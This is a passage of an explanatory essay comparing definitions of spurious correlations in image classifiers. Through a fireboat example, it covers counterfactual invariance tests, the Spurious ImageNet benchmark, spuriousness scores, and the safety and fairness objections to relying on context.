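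The sea may also affect the labels. An annotator who sees a blurred red shape may call it a fireboat because there is water around it. If this happens in 5% of the photographs and removing the water would change those labels, the sea's effect is 0.05. Kumar and colleagues' penalty would then train the classifier to respond to the sea by that amount, although water doesn't make a vessel a fireboat.

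The direction of causation also determines which statistical test is appropriate. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from an attribute Z that an analyst thinks should not matter. The prediction should stay the same whatever value Z takes:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

Image collections rarely contain two photographs that differ only in Z, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that a classifier unaffected by Z must meet and that researchers can check in ordinary data. If the label causes the image, the classifier's predictions must be independent of Z among images with the same label. If the image causes the label, and Z and the label are correlated only through a common cause, the predictions must be independent of Z across all images.

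A classifier can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose the sea appears in 90 of 100 photographs of fireboats and 10 of 100 photographs of fire engines. A perfect classifier answers "fireboat" for 90% of the photographs with sea and 10% of those without. It meets the first condition, because its answer never varies within a category, but it fails the second. Training for the second condition on these photographs would penalise correct answers.

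### The reliance causes errors when the association changes

Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if we don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. They find such correlations by comparing collections of data. For example, if 80% of cows stand on green pasture in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the link between cows and green varies, so a classifier should not depend on it.

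Neuhaus and colleagues look for the resulting errors directly. They call a correlated feature spurious when the classifier picks it up, and harmful when it is enough to make the classifier predict a class when no object of that class is in the image. They accept that some spurious features are harmless, since people use context too. Their term "harmful" is therefore closest in meaning to "spurious" in the third account.

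One way to find candidate spurious features is to multiply each activation in a network's last hidden layer by its weight for a category, then use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the category's training images vary most. These directions often correspond to subgroups of images, such as hummingbirds at feeders. A researcher inspected ten directions for every ImageNet category, which took about 13 hours, and marked those that mainly showed something other than the object. After a second person checked the marked directions, 322 remained, in 230 categories.

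The researchers then looked for photographs that show the feature without the object, mostly in OpenImages, a collection of 9 million pictures. They found photographs of feeders that four different networks classified as hummingbirds, graffiti classified as freight cars, and water jets classified as fireboats. They collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features into a test set called Spurious ImageNet.

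Their main measure is an AUC, the chance that the network gives a category a higher probability on a random photograph of that category than on a random photograph of the feature alone. A network that doesn't rely on the feature should score close to 1.

| Network | Training images | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained to resist tampering | standard ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | standard ImageNet | 0.803 |
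| ConvNeXt-L | larger ImageNet, then standard | 0.910 |
| BEiT-L | larger ImageNet, then standard | 0.921 |

The larger ImageNet has categories of its own for some of the features, including bird feeders, which probably explains part of the improvement.

These are real photographs, so the errors can't be artefacts of editing. But a photograph entered the test set only if at least two of four networks had already misclassified it. The scores therefore measure how badly networks do on known failures, not how often they mistake a typical picture of a water jet for a fireboat. The test also checks only whether a spurious feature causes a false detection, so a classifier that fails to recognise fireboats in dry dock can still get a perfect score.

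The spuriousness score of Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, covers the other direction. It compares accuracy on a category's images with and without the attribute:

score = tanh( | log( accuracy with attribute / accuracy without attribute ) | )

If a classifier recognises 90% of fireboats at sea and 45% of the others, the ratio is 2 and the score is 0.6. If it recognises 81% of the others, the score is about 0.1. Because the score is an absolute value, an attribute that lowers accuracy also scores high.

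The score is defined as zero if all or none of the category's images have the attribute. Zheng and colleagues intend this to exclude parts of the object. It works for a fireboat's hull if every photograph shows the hull, but if spray hides it in some and accuracy drops on those, the hull gets a high score. If every training photograph of a fireboat shows the sea, the sea scores zero, although a classifier is then especially likely to rely on it. The score is also computed on the training images, so a network that has memorised them will have scores near zero for every attribute.

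### Four attributes, three verdicts

The table assumes that the classifier responds to all four attributes.

| Attribute | Not part of the object | No causal effect on the label | Errors when the association changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | Not spurious | Not spurious if the label is an annotator's decision | Spurious if the classifier calls tugboats fireboats |
| Sea | Spurious | Spurious, unless annotators use it when the boat is unclear | Spurious if empty sea gets the label or a boat in dry dock loses it |
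| Red paint | Spurious by the definition, but probably not by the workers' question | Spurious if annotators still recognise a repainted boat | Spurious if white fireboats lose the label or red tugboats get it |
| Photographer's watermark | Spurious | Spurious, unless it names the fire brigade | Spurious once the pictures come from other photographers |

The accounts come closest to agreeing on the watermark. But under the third account, relying on it is not spurious if every picture the classifier is given comes from the same photographer and the marks keep appearing with the same vessels.

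The hull satisfies Neuhaus and colleagues' formal definition of a correlated feature, since some fireboat photographs don't show the hull and many photographs show a hull but no fireboat. But it would never appear among their findings, because their labellers mark only components that show something other than the object. The third account, as they apply it, therefore depends on the judgement central to the first.

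The accounts differ most on red paint. The paint is on the boat, but repainting a fireboat doesn't change what kind of boat it is. Whether relying on red causes errors depends on where the classifier is used. It would cause no trouble in a port with red fireboats and grey tugboats, but it would in a port with white fireboats.

The number of false positives a method has depends on which account is used. In the invented count for Spurious Attribute Probing, the model relied on 16 of the 28 flagged attributes. Under the first account, all 16 are correct flags, because the method flags only non-core attributes. If six of them never cause an error where the model is used, only ten are correct under the third account, and the share of correct flags falls from 57% to 36%.

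### When context is good evidence

Fireboats work on water in every port, and this is unlikely to change. In a comparable example from Bell and Wang, the phase of the moon determines both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. The tides and the brightness do not cause each other, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable enough to predict one from the other.

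Such evidence is most useful when the object is hard to see. Suppose a blurred vehicle is equally likely to be a fireboat or a fire engine, and the sea appears in 95% of fireboat photographs and 5% of fire engine photographs. If the photograph shows the sea, the probability that the vehicle is a fireboat rises from 50% to 95%. A classifier that ignored the sea would be right only half the time. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that, for a class of regression models, learning spurious correlations can improve predictions on data like the training data.

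Neuhaus and colleagues' correction, SpuFix, subtracts the positive contribution of the spurious components from a category's output. It raised the average AUC of their main network from 0.630 to 0.763 but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the new errors were in categories such as "puck", where the object is often not visible in the test picture and only the surroundings indicate the category. Neuhaus and colleagues consider these errors a good sign, but someone who wants to sort sports photographs may prefer a classifier that uses the surroundings.

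*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) defends the use of context that isn't stable. It calls a feature stable if P(Y | feature) is the same in every environment. In Arjovsky and colleagues' two-class version of ColoredMNIST, the digit's shape is stable and gives the right label 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the environment, but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training produced a classifier with 17.1% test accuracy, and Arjovsky and colleagues' method reached 66.9% by mostly ignoring colour. But colour still predicts the label in the test images, and a classifier that reversed the association between colour and label found in training could be right 90% of the time.

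The method learns the new meaning from unlabelled images, using the stable feature as a guide. Suppose a classifier based on hulls is right for 75% of fireboats and 75% of fire engines, whether or not there is sea. It is now in a new city, where a share q of the photographs with sea show fireboats. It will label a share s of these photographs as fireboats:

s = 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.5q

If s is 70%, then q is 90%, and the sea is strong evidence for a fireboat. If s is 30%, then q is 10%, perhaps because the local fire engines park on the seafront, and the sea is evidence against a fireboat. The classifier can combine this estimate with visual evidence from the hull.

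The proof requires the stable and unstable features to be independent once the category and environment are known. This condition would fail if water raised the hull score, because the guide would then make its mistakes mainly on photographs with sea. In theory, a guide that is right only slightly more often than chance is sufficient, given enough unlabelled pictures from the new place.

### Objections from safety and fairness

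In a safety-critical setting, good average accuracy is not enough. If a classifier recognises 99% of fireboats afloat and 40% of those in dry dock, and one in a hundred is in dry dock, its overall accuracy is still 98.4%. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore judge a classifier by its worst environment:

R(f) = max over environments e of R_e(f)

where R_e is the average loss in environment e. By this standard, the failures in dry dock count in full however rare they are.

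Bell and Wang describe a network that was trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from three American hospitals and learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token's position differed between hospitals, and so did the frequency of the disease. The token was useful evidence of pneumonia in images from those hospitals, but it does not show the condition of a patient's lungs, and a new hospital may place it differently.

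Ordinary testing may not reveal a spurious reliance. In *SpurBreast*, Won and colleagues (2025) built sets of breast MRI scans in which a feature such as the patient's ethnicity correlates with the presence of a tumour. They point out that a model can use such a correlation to do well in both training and validation, then do much worse on scans where the correlation is absent.

The fairness objection applies even to stable correlations, because it concerns the effect on people when a model uses them. Online abuse often targets minorities, so comments that mention a minority group are more likely to be abusive. Bell and Wang note that a filter that uses this correlation will also penalise innocent comments that mention the group. Similarly, most nurses are women, but an image generator that draws every nurse as a woman reinforces the stereotype.

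Annotation like Singla and Feizi's can miss these cases. They warn that it may not find attributes such as gender or race, which a heatmap can't confine to one region. Wang and colleagues, however, found a sign of racial bias with related methods. On CelebA, some neurons that mattered for hair colour responded to faces, and the photographs that activated them most and least showed people of different races. A classifier that links brown skin with brown hair is likely to fail for people with brown skin and blond hair.

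Veitch and colleagues require that predictions stay the same when Z changes. When Z is a protected attribute such as race, this requirement is equivalent to counterfactual fairness and implies one of two weaker standards, depending on the causal structure. Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of race overall, while equalized odds requires independence only among people with the same true label. Veitch and colleagues suggest that causal structure could guide the choice between these standards, but leave open whether that would be ethically sound.
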